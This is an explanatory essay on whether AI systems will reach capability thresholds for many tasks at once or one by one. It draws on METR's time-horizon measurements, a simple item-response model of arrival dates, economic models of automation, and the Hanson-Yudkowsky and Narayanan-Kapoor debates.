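# Do AI capability thresholds arrive simultaneously across many tasks?

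## What it means for capabilities to arrive together

An AI capability threshold is the level of performance at which an AI system counts as able to do a particular task, such as drafting a contract clause or fixing a software bug. People who study AI progress disagree about how close together systems will reach these thresholds. Systems might reach the thresholds for most economically useful tasks within a span of a few years, or they might master one kind of work after another over decades. The evidence comes from benchmark statistics, labour economics and the history of earlier machines. Some of the disagreement arises because people use phrases like "all at once" to mean different things.

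Whether capabilities arrive together affects how well governments, firms and workers could prepare. If AI systems could do bookkeeping competently ten years before they could litigate competently, lawyers could watch what happened to bookkeepers, and bookkeepers would have other office work to move into. If AI systems crossed the thresholds for most office work within a two-year period, nobody would have much of a precedent. Warning time, the interval between a sign that people could act on and the arrival of the capability that matters, would then be short for almost everyone at once.

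Even in software, where measurement is probably best, specialists have had trouble forecasting a year ahead. On 14 January 2026, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by December the best AI system would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. At the time, the best measured system could do the same for tasks of about five hours. Within weeks, Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was estimated at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

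### Tasks, thresholds and dates

A task here is a unit of work with a recognisable result. The usual catalogue is O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each belonging to one occupation. It separates core tasks, which are critical to the occupation, from supplemental ones, which are less relevant or less important. In an earlier release, 923 of the 1,016 occupations had task statements, so an occupation with task statements has roughly twenty tasks.

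O*NET is useful because it is broad, but its entries describe duties and don't specify how long the work takes or what counts as doing it successfully. A duty like preparing financial reports would cover both a one-page summary and a month's work on consolidated accounts, and an AI system might manage the summary years before the accounts. Any count of "tasks AI can do" therefore depends to some extent on how finely the catalogue divides the work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a task more strictly, as a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Under this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

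A capability threshold has two parts, a success rate and a standard of quality, and changing either can greatly shift the arrival date. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that the research institute Epoch AI gave six models real work from its own staff and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's own index of capabilities. A lower standard, such as a draft that a colleague could finish quickly, can only make the arrival date earlier. As for the success rate, Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, pointed out that where mistakes are costly and hard to detect, a system may need to succeed at least 98% of the time before automation is worthwhile.

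Companies' safety policies use "threshold" in another sense. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in capabilities. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it might imminently meet this threshold, and Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. That threshold concerns the combined effect of many abilities on one company's research, whereas "threshold" here always refers to a single task.

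A task's arrival date is when the best available system first passes the threshold for it. Arrival is clustered when the dates of many tasks fall close together and staggered when they are years apart. Adoption, the use of a capability by firms and households, is separate from arrival. A firm may need years to reorganise around a tool that could already do the work, so employment figures are a better guide to adoption than to arrival.

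### The time horizon

Working out when capabilities arrive requires a measure of how hard tasks are. The best-known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the system itself works, which is usually several times less than a person would take on the tasks it completes.

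Long tasks are expensive to make and to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With so few long tasks, estimates for the strongest systems are imprecise. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

An AI system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks, but that average can come largely from tasks that it either can or cannot do. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were all successes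 or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on the time a task takes humans and repeated runs were independent.

METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks with clear success criteria, and it bases each task's length on how long it takes someone new to the project. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

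### Abruptness, spread and correlation

People often mix up three quantities when they argue about timing. Abruptness is how fast success on a given task climbs from rare to usual, spread is how widely tasks vary in difficulty, and correlation is how closely progress on one task tracks progress on others. A sudden jump on one test is evidence of abruptness, but it doesn't show whether other tasks will soon follow. Even when scores rise together on many tests, which is evidence of correlation, some tasks may remain out of reach for a long time.

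Correlation is the hardest of these to establish, because the tasks that are easy to score are also the easiest to train models on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to show. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update of METR's measurements, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons kept growing exponentially on some kinds of work. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, and models did worse than people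 at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, but they suggest that progress on checkable work carries over only partly to work that calls for judgment.

### A small model of arrival dates

Designers of exams have long used a simple formula that helps to keep these quantities apart. It is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, and it works with log-odds: the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0. A rate of 10% has −2.2, a rate of 90% has 2.2, and a rate of 99% has 4.6. The model sets

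log-odds of success on task i = ability − difficulty of task i

so a system has an even chance at any task whose difficulty equals its ability.

Suppose that the ability of the best available system grows by a constant amount, g, each year. There is some support for this. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, fitted models of this family to thousands of snapshots of language models in training, with questions from ten benchmarks. Ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A developer that multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year would then gain about the same ability every year, other things being equal. The arrival date of a task, counted in years from now, is

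(difficulty of the task + log-odds at the threshold − ability now) ÷ g

If ability grows by g = 1.5 units a year, success on one task takes about 2.9 years to go from 10% to 90%, because ability must rise by 4.4 units. This time measures the abruptness. The spread depends on how much tasks vary in difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 units, arrival dates have a standard deviation of 1.5 ÷ 1.5, or one year, and about two-thirds of all tasks arrive within a two-year window. If the standard deviation of difficulty is 6 units, arrival dates have a standard deviation of four years, and the window for two-thirds of tasks is eight years.

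The two cases also look different at any given time, even though a single ability, growing at the same rate, drives both. When the system succeeds half the time on the middle task, in the narrow case it succeeds 82% of the time on a task one standard deviation easier and 18% of the time on a task one standard deviation harder. In the wide case, the figures are 99.8% and 0.2%. An observer would see a system that is mediocre at nearly everything in the narrow case, and one that is superb at some tasks and useless at the rest in the wide case.

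METR's time horizon fits the same formula if the logarithm of human time stands in for difficulty. One then needs the success-duration slope, which is how fast the log-odds of success fall as tasks take humans longer. Suppose they fall by 0.75 for each doubling of task length, and the horizon doubles twice a year. Then g is 1.5, a difficulty spread of 1.5 corresponds to a factor of four in human time, and a spread of 6 corresponds to a factor of 256. Kwa put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, but the slope of 0.75 is only for illustration. At two doublings a year, work with a horizon a thousand times shorter would lag by about ten doublings, or five years.

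At g = 1.5, raising the success threshold from 50% to 99% delays a capability by about 3.1 years, and raising it to 99.9% adds another year and a half. If every task needs 99%, all the dates move later by the same amount and stay as clustered as before. But if some tasks need 99% and others only 50%, tasks of equal difficulty can arrive three years apart.

These last figures are the least reliable in the model because they depend on the far end of the curve, where almost nobody has data. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, the best possible score would be 98%, and every system's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

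In this basic version, every task has the same steepness. Exam designers often add a number, called discrimination, that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. Raising it makes the success rate on each task climb faster without changing the date it reaches 50%, so abruptness and clustering can vary independently. The combinations below all use g = 1.5.

| Discrimination | Standard deviation of difficulty | Time from 10% to 90% on one task | Standard deviation of arrival dates | What an observer would see |
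|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 years | 1 year | Most tasks improve slowly, side by side |
| 1 | 6 | 2.9 years | 4 years | Slow improvement, with some tasks many years behind |
| 4 | 1.5 | 9 months | 1 year | Tasks fall abruptly, most of them within a few years |
| 4 | 6 | 9 months | 4 years | Tasks fall abruptly, one after another |

Capabilities can arrive years apart even when they all depend on a single shared ability. In the wide case, every gain in ability helps with every task, and every system ranks the tasks in the same order of difficulty. Yet 95% of the arrival dates still span about 16 years, because some tasks are so much harder than others. Evidence for one general ability is therefore not enough to show that most tasks will arrive together. We also need to know how widely the tasks vary in difficulty.

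The second lesson is that separate skills can arrive together. In a version of the example with two unrelated skills, such as tax law and circuit design, training on one does nothing for the other. If both start six units below their thresholds and developers raise each by 1.5 units a year, both arrive in four years. If developers put half as much effort into circuit design and it gains 0.75 units a year, it arrives in eight. The skills arrive together in the first case because developers put equal effort into both. That would end if developers lost interest in one skill, or found it hard to train because nobody could score the attempts. To an outside observer, parallel effort and shared ability look much the same, since either way each new system does better at both kinds of work.

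### Ability has no natural unit

Many claims about sudden progress concern ability itself, such as that it leapt or is accelerating, but researchers observe only success and failure on tasks. They get the numbers on the ability scale by fitting a model to those results. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the model's predictions, and neither does doubling them all, as long as the discrimination is halved. These changes are harmless, like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

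Changing the ability scale nonlinearly is a bigger problem. If we replace ability with its exponential and adjust the formula to match, steady growth becomes exponential growth. Every predicted success rate and every system's rank stay the same, so no test result could show which scale is right. The logistic formula is a convention that makes the original scale look natural.

How large a jump in time horizon looks depends on whether it is measured in hours or doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The increase in hours was larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it amounted to about 1.3 doublings, or eight to nine months of progress at Kwa's long-run rate.

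An hour is a real unit, but equal proportional increases in human time do not always mean equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty on METR's 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between about two and thirty minutes, meaning that tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI systems. An advance in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The same analysis gives some support to the assumption of steady growth. Its estimates of ability, suitably rescaled, lie almost exactly on METR's plot of the logarithm of the horizon, which has risen roughly in a straight line over time. The fit did not use release dates, so the method did not build in that straight line. The result holds for software tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen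 and Fithian saw no reason why longer tasks should follow the same relation.

Measuring in calendar time avoids most of this difficulty. The date when a system first passes a stated threshold is the same on every scale of ability, and so is the number of years between 10% and 90% success on a given task. Dates are also less sensitive to measurement error than horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that a plausible systematic error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or seven to eight months at Kwa's long-run rate, which is a small error if the question is whether tasks arrive two years apart or twenty. So "together" here means close in calendar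 time, at stated thresholds, and "sudden" refers to how many months success on a named task takes to rise.

### Three views

On one view, performance on most tasks depends on a single general ability, or "general factor" in statistics, so most tasks will come within reach at about the same time as that ability grows. Others hold that AI systems master tasks one by one, because each kind of work depends on its own data, training and tools, which some kinds have and others lack. On a third view, performance improves across a broad range of tasks at once but gradually, so systems are partly reliable at most kinds of work for years before they are fully reliable at many.

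## The view that one general ability brings most tasks within reach together

The main argument for this view is an analogy with the human brain. People use their brains to farm, practise law and design bridges, although none of these activities existed while the brain was evolving. The learning ability that evolved in hunter-gatherers was enough for nearly all later work. If an AI system could learn as generally, it should become able to do most kinds of work at about the same time.

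### The argument from the human brain

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) covers whether one AI system could become far more capable in many fields at once, a take-off known in slang as "foom". Robin Hanson, an economist, expected progress to depend on knowledge built up field by field and on specialised components from many companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the basic design of the learning system mattered more.

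Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarises the argument, humans became much more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, progressing far faster than before. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky inferred that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have brought many abilities with it. He told the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2021 that there are "ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once".

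Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do useful work, and a trait that isn't being selected for can jump when circumstances change. But AI developers aim at usefulness from the start, so it should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the jump still shows what is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us whether developers' present methods would produce such a jump. Yudkowsky acknowledged that gradient descent, the method of small corrections that trains today's neural networks, follows a somewhat more incremental path.

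Being able to learn any task also differs from being able to do every task. A person with a healthy brain needs years of training to practise law, and few people master both law and engineering. The brain argument therefore supports simultaneous arrival only if an AI system can learn each profession quickly. Software has an advantage here, because a skill that one copy has learned is available to all the others.

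Yudkowsky similarly argued that the brains of an average person and of Einstein are almost identical compared with those of a mouse and a chimpanzee, so an AI system that reached ordinary human ability should soon pass exceptional human ability. AI would then be able to do specialists' tasks shortly after everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this inference. Some people may have better-made copies of the same design, and similarity between brains is weak evidence of how hard it is to engineer each level of performance from scratch.

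*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) discusses AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that used one neural network, studied no human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It had not needed centuries of human Go knowledge, which Yudkowsky took as support for an earlier remark: "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Hanson replied that a Go program covers a tiny part of what an economy needs. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that one ability can arrive abruptly, but weak evidence that many arrive together.

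Language models fit the argument better. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computing power, and beat many specialised programs without further training for the task. Even so, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the incidental predictions both men made in their debate, concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better".

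### A worker for any remote job

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), who used to work at OpenAI, expected AI development to lead to something like a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could join a company much as a new employee working from home does. It would read the same documents, use the same software and ask the same colleagues for help as a human employee, so accountants and paralegals would not need separate products.

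Much of the work of automation is rearranging jobs around a machine that can do only part of them. If a system that can do 40% of a job is too awkward to use, and one that can do all of it needs no rearranging, a modest gain in ability could make many jobs automatable at about the same time. This reasoning holds only if most jobs require the same missing abilities, such as keeping track of a project for months or knowing when to ask, and those abilities arrive for all of the jobs together.

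### Tasks ranked by complexity

Economists have built formal versions of the view. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into tasks much smaller than the entries in O\*NET and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to perform the task. This often differs from how hard people find the task. Arithmetic is trivial for a computer, while walking over uneven ground, which people do without thinking, takes a great deal of computation. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox.

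At any time, machines can do every task below a certain complexity and none above it. This frontier, I, grows exponentially at a rate g:

I at time t = I at the start × e^(gt)

What happens next depends on how the tasks are distributed. Korinek and Suh consider two main cases.

In one case, human tasks have a maximum complexity because the brain is a finite computer, so the automation frontier must pass the most complex task in a finite time. The simulations begin with 61% of tasks already automated. The rest are automated at a constant rate, about two percentage points a year for 20 years in one scenario and about eight a year for five years in another.

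In the other case, complexity has no upper limit, so some tasks would always need people. The distribution has a long tail, which is thicker when the parameter λ is smaller, and the share of tasks that still need people shrinks at the rate λ × g. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, that rate is 1% a year, so half of the remaining tasks would still need people after about 69 years.

Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. All the tasks are needed to make the final product, so while people are scarce relative to machines, the work that only people can do pays well. Automation at first raises wages by making the economy more productive. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, and eventually some of them have to compete directly with machines. From then on, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does. With one unit of labour and the 4.6 units of capital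 that the simulations start with, workers reach this point when 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or about 82%, of tasks are automated.

So wages can collapse well before the last task is automated. In the five-year scenario they collapse after about three years, and once automation is complete, no amount of saving can prevent it. With an unlimited tail, under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, wages keep rising as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks faster, wages collapse, even though some work always remains for people. In the summary of the paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, rising wages therefore depend on automation that "proceeds sufficiently slowly", whereas in the original abstract they depended on a sufficiently thick tail. A thick tail and a slow frontier have the same effect because only the product of λ and g matters.

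A fourth scenario combines the two cases. AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of other tasks. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year as investment catches up.

The model makes the general-ability view precise but can't show that it is true, because the model assumes that a single number ranks all tasks. An upper limit on complexity also guarantees only that automation eventually finishes, which could take five years or 500. Korinek and Suh took their figures of 20 and five years not from measurements of tasks but from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AI able to do everything people can was 5 to 20 years away.

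### How much more computing the hardest tasks need

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson tried to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the change within a year if they gave it priority. He measured the distance between the two in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles.

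Davidson's best guess, based on several rough comparisons, was that the full set of tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first 20%, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute; two more improvements of that size might cover the distance | About 100,000 times |
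| Language benchmarks | Models seem likely to solve some with 10,000 times less compute than others, and real jobs vary more | More than 10,000 times |
| Brain size and IQ | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, if a weak correlation holds far outside its range | 10 to 100 times |
| Length of training tasks | Some work may need training on tasks that take a month of thought, instead of ten seconds | More than 100,000 times |
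| Trouble with partial automation | A system good enough to take over parts of jobs may be nearly good enough for whole jobs | Smaller than otherwise |

The estimate is lower because of the brain evidence, which is the weakest evidence for this purpose. Davidson acknowledged that it ignores the possibility that AI has large advantages over people at some tasks and not at others. A system with such uneven abilities could automate 20% of work long before it could do the rest. The comparison between benchmarks allows for uneven abilities and suggests a wider gap.

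Davidson first estimated how long it would take to close a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute if only human investment drove progress. Effective compute would grow about threefold a year on average, so closing the gap would take eight years. A fuller model of investment, with more bottlenecks, raised the estimate to 12 years. Including AI's effect on research cut it to about five.

When AI does half the tasks in designing chips and algorithms, researchers can put all their time into the other half, which at least doubles the work done each year. Output rises further because developers can run far more AI workers than there are human researchers, although the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Faster research produces more effective compute, which automates more tasks. Davidson also assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so this feedback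 is already strong when the economy as a whole reaches 20% automation.

The well-known estimate of three years is the median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions. The median gap in those simulations was about 2,000-fold, smaller than the 10,000-fold gap, because Davidson excluded combinations of assumptions which implied that AI could already do more than it visibly could. After adjusting for what the model left out, Davidson kept a median of three years but gave a 10% chance to less than four months and a 20% chance to more than ten years. That range includes both clustered and staggered arrival.

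Critics have objected to both the size of the gap and the way the model uses it. The model's code also uses the gap to set the compute requirements for the easiest tasks. Suppose the estimate for the hardest tasks rises a thousandfold while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays the same. In the model, the compute needed for the first 5% of tasks then falls about twelvefold, and the surge of investment that Davidson expected at 6% arrives two and a half years earlier. There is no obvious reason why a higher requirement for the hardest tasks should lower the requirement for the easiest ones. Removing this link lengthens the crossing in the example from about 8.6 years to 11.

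A more basic objection is that the later tasks may lack good training data, or ways to score attempts, rather than compute. The gap could then last for decades even if the computing requirement were modest. Davidson listed the absence of data as a limitation of the model. The model also allows "AI that can do all cognitive tasks" to be a collection of narrow systems, an interpretation that Davidson thought suited it better. So a short crossing time would not by itself be evidence for one general ability.

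Later work has changed the estimates of both the gap and the speed of crossing it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the gap at 0.52 of the distance, in orders of magnitude, from the largest training run at the start to full automation. If that distance is about 11 orders of magnitude, a figure from one of its calculations, the gap is about 500,000-fold, considerably wider than Davidson's. But effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year by early 2025. At that pace, a 10,000-fold gap would take 3.7 years to cross and a 500,000-fold gap 5.3 years, even with no help from automated research.

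### What would count against the view

The view would be weakened if AI systems with high general ability kept failing at whole classes of work for many years. A large gap between tasks at a single date would not refute it.

Physical work may be an exception. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which physical tasks need about ten million times as much computation as cognitive ones. If the world's AI computing capacity grows by 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Much of that 80-year delay comes from assuming such slow growth. If capacity doubled every year, the delay would be about 23 years, which is still far too long to count as arriving together.

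Many people who hold the view would reply that they never meant to include robots. Epoch AI treats remote work, which a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, as a category that AI might automate well before physical jobs. Limiting the view to remote work is reasonable, but it makes unevenness within remote work more important. All six models failed in Epoch's trial, which is a small example of this unevenness. It would become a serious problem for the view if several further generations of models improved rapidly on general tests and still fell short on the same parts of the job.

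## The view that tasks fall one by one

Robin Hanson would expect roughly this kind of lasting unevenness. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of which help with only some problems. A lawyer drafting a contract relies on many small pieces of know-how, and few of them would help an engineer design a bridge. If developers have to give AI systems most of these pieces separately, the systems will become able to do different kinds of work at different times.

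### Big lumps and small ones

Hanson's argument depends on "lumpiness", or how much of a total comes from a few large pieces. Innovation in a field is lumpy if a few breakthroughs account for most of its progress, and a toolkit is lumpy if a few general tools provide most of its value. Hanson thought both kinds of lumpiness were unusual.

His most concrete measure of innovation was academic citations. Researchers cite a few papers heavily, but those papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field. He also noted that the best locomotives improved unevenly from about 1800, but even the largest jumps in speed or energy efficiency were a small part of the total improvement. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, did strike him as a lump, but one in line with others from the previous 70 years of computing.

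As for tools, he said that "most of the value is in lots of little things", both in what people learn at school and at work and in what gives one firm or nation an edge over another. He suspected that people expect intelligence to be different because they associate it with academic subjects like mathematics, where a few principles explain a great deal. Finding one piece of intelligence would be a huge advance if it had only ten, but no single discovery would matter very much if it has 100,000.

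The citation evidence seems weak. Citations in mathematics follow the same distribution as in every other field, although a few theorems appear to matter far more than the rest, so citations may reflect academic habits more than the importance of ideas. Even if innovations are small, AI could still become capable of many tasks at about the same time, because a thousand minor improvements in how developers train language models might each help a little with nearly every task. Hanson's case for staggered arrival therefore depends on his claim about tools, which he supported in the interview with broad comparisons rather than measurements.

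Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) applies the idea to AI products. A lump here is a service that covers many tasks and would be much less efficient if separate suppliers handled the parts. Hanson compared the scope of such services with the size of firms. Most scholars today don't think that even unregulated firms would grow into the few giant monopolies that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in. A company tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its core business, or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy from a specialist. Hanson expected the same forces to limit the scope of AI services, and thought any system of very wide scope would need a lot of internal structure.

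This comparison is about who supplies a service, not when AI becomes able to perform it. Thousands of small firms could start selling competent AI services in the same year.

### Drexler's separate services

Hanson was commenting on *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and software testing, which together could do what people expect of a general intelligence. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle multilingual puns in hundreds of languages better than any human translator but would still be a translation app.

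Drexler also distinguished being competent at a task from learning it, and treated developing new services as another service. His account therefore offers uncertain support for the one-by-one view. If AI systems could build new services quickly and cheaply, hundreds of narrow ones might arrive within months of each other.

Drexler mainly argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent pursuing its own goals, and the order in which AI becomes able to do different tasks was not central to that argument. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, lists some questions on which Drexler has said little, including which effects of AI will come first and what to make of the trend towards very big models.

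### Knowledge that comes only from use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more directly for delay in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. As Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* summarises it, developers often can't improve an AI product until people have used the previous version. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, needed three hours of training to surpass every human chess player. Waymo's driverless cars have been in development for about 20 years, because engineers had to put each version on the road to discover its mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla, recalled a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo around 2014, but the product took many more years.

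Tests outside the workplace can hide this problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the US bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was very weak evidence of its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge. A sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

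In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Narayanan accepted that AI systems could learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each. But he said "that learning will often need to happen within real organizations doing real tasks". If so, AI's ability to do a task depends partly on adoption. Some firms must use a mediocre system before developers can produce a good one, and AI will learn to do the work of cautious or heavily regulated industries later.

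### Why some skills would improve more slowly

In the earlier example of tax law and circuit design, the skill that improved half as fast took twice as long to arrive. Anyone arguing for staggered arrival therefore has to explain why some skills would improve several times faster than others.

One reason is that developers have much more data for some tasks than for others. Public text and code are plentiful, but companies keep a lot of valuable knowledge as trade secrets, and privacy rules prevent developers from using other records. Much of what staff know about how their organisation does things has also never been written down.

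Checking results is also much easier in some fields. A chess program can play millions of games and immediately find out who won each one. Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) points out that an AI system can't write millions of legal arguments and get equally fast and accurate feedback on which are good.

Tasks also differ in how much harm a mistake does. Narayanan found AI tools that research a subject and write a report more useful than agents that shop online, because a shopping agent's mistakes are costly. When mistakes do more harm, a system needs a higher success rate, and people are less willing to let it practise on them. Some tasks also require knowledge that doesn't exist yet. For example, finding out whether a drug is safe requires trials on people, however good the system that designed it.

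Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) how groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He argued that the parts of the brain that see and move evolved over a billion years, so people are "prodigious olympians" at perception and movement and don't notice how hard these are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he suspected that it seems difficult only because people haven't had time to become good at it.

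Narayanan rejects this, although he too expects progress to be uneven. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find these uninteresting and leave them out, which makes the paradox seem to hold generally. Computer vision used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines, until performance improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, but researchers had only recently begun to run them on graphics chips.

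Computer vision came decades after competent chess programs, which makes it a good example of staggered arrival. But it also suggests that Moravec's explanation, that skills like vision are hard because they took a billion years to evolve, is a poor guide to how long the remaining delays will last. Vision had a breakthrough once suitable hardware was available, and robotics could have one too.

The obstacles to automating a task also tend to occur together. Programming has many public examples and automatic tests, its mistakes are usually easy to undo, and it requires no body. Caring for a frail patient at home has almost none of these advantages. If most work resembled one or the other, AI would become able to do tasks in two large groups, years apart, rather than one by one.

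### Language models as a counterexample

The main objection is that general-purpose language models have replaced many specialised systems. One model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, all of which used to need separate software.

Some critics anticipated this in 2019. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quoted, argued that deep learning usually works best when developers train one system on a whole problem instead of assembling a system from designed parts. He expected separate services to come first because they need less computing power, but he thought a single general system would later outperform them at most tasks. Another critic thought that if many services needed similar faculties, merging the services would be more efficient.

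Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems and that language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. But he argued that companies still adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and that a general model makes specialising easier. This is a fair defence of his services model, but it gives little support to staggered arrival, because the easier it is to adapt one model to a new job, the closer together AI should become able to do different jobs.

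The objection is a bigger problem for Hanson, who also studied the automation of US jobs with Keller Scholl. After AlphaGo Zero, he argued that one big advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how lumpy AI progress is, but that two in a row would be stronger evidence. Language models are a good candidate for the second. Their developers improved them in many steps, which fits his account of innovation, but a single tool that is useful across so much office work doesn't fit his account of toolkits. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long. Even if he is wrong about the pace, he could still be right that AI will master the last tasks long after the first.

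Narayanan and Kapoor have replied mostly by separating capability from its effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their position as a claim about impacts, which they expect to be "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". That claim could hold even if AI became capable of every task in the same year, provided that firms were slow to use those capabilities. Only their earlier point about learning from use bears on when capabilities arrive.

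They did change their minds about why adoption feels so fast. They had blamed a cognitive bias, but came to think it feels fast because companies now release each new capability to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. They still thought actual adoption was slow. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. They also conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

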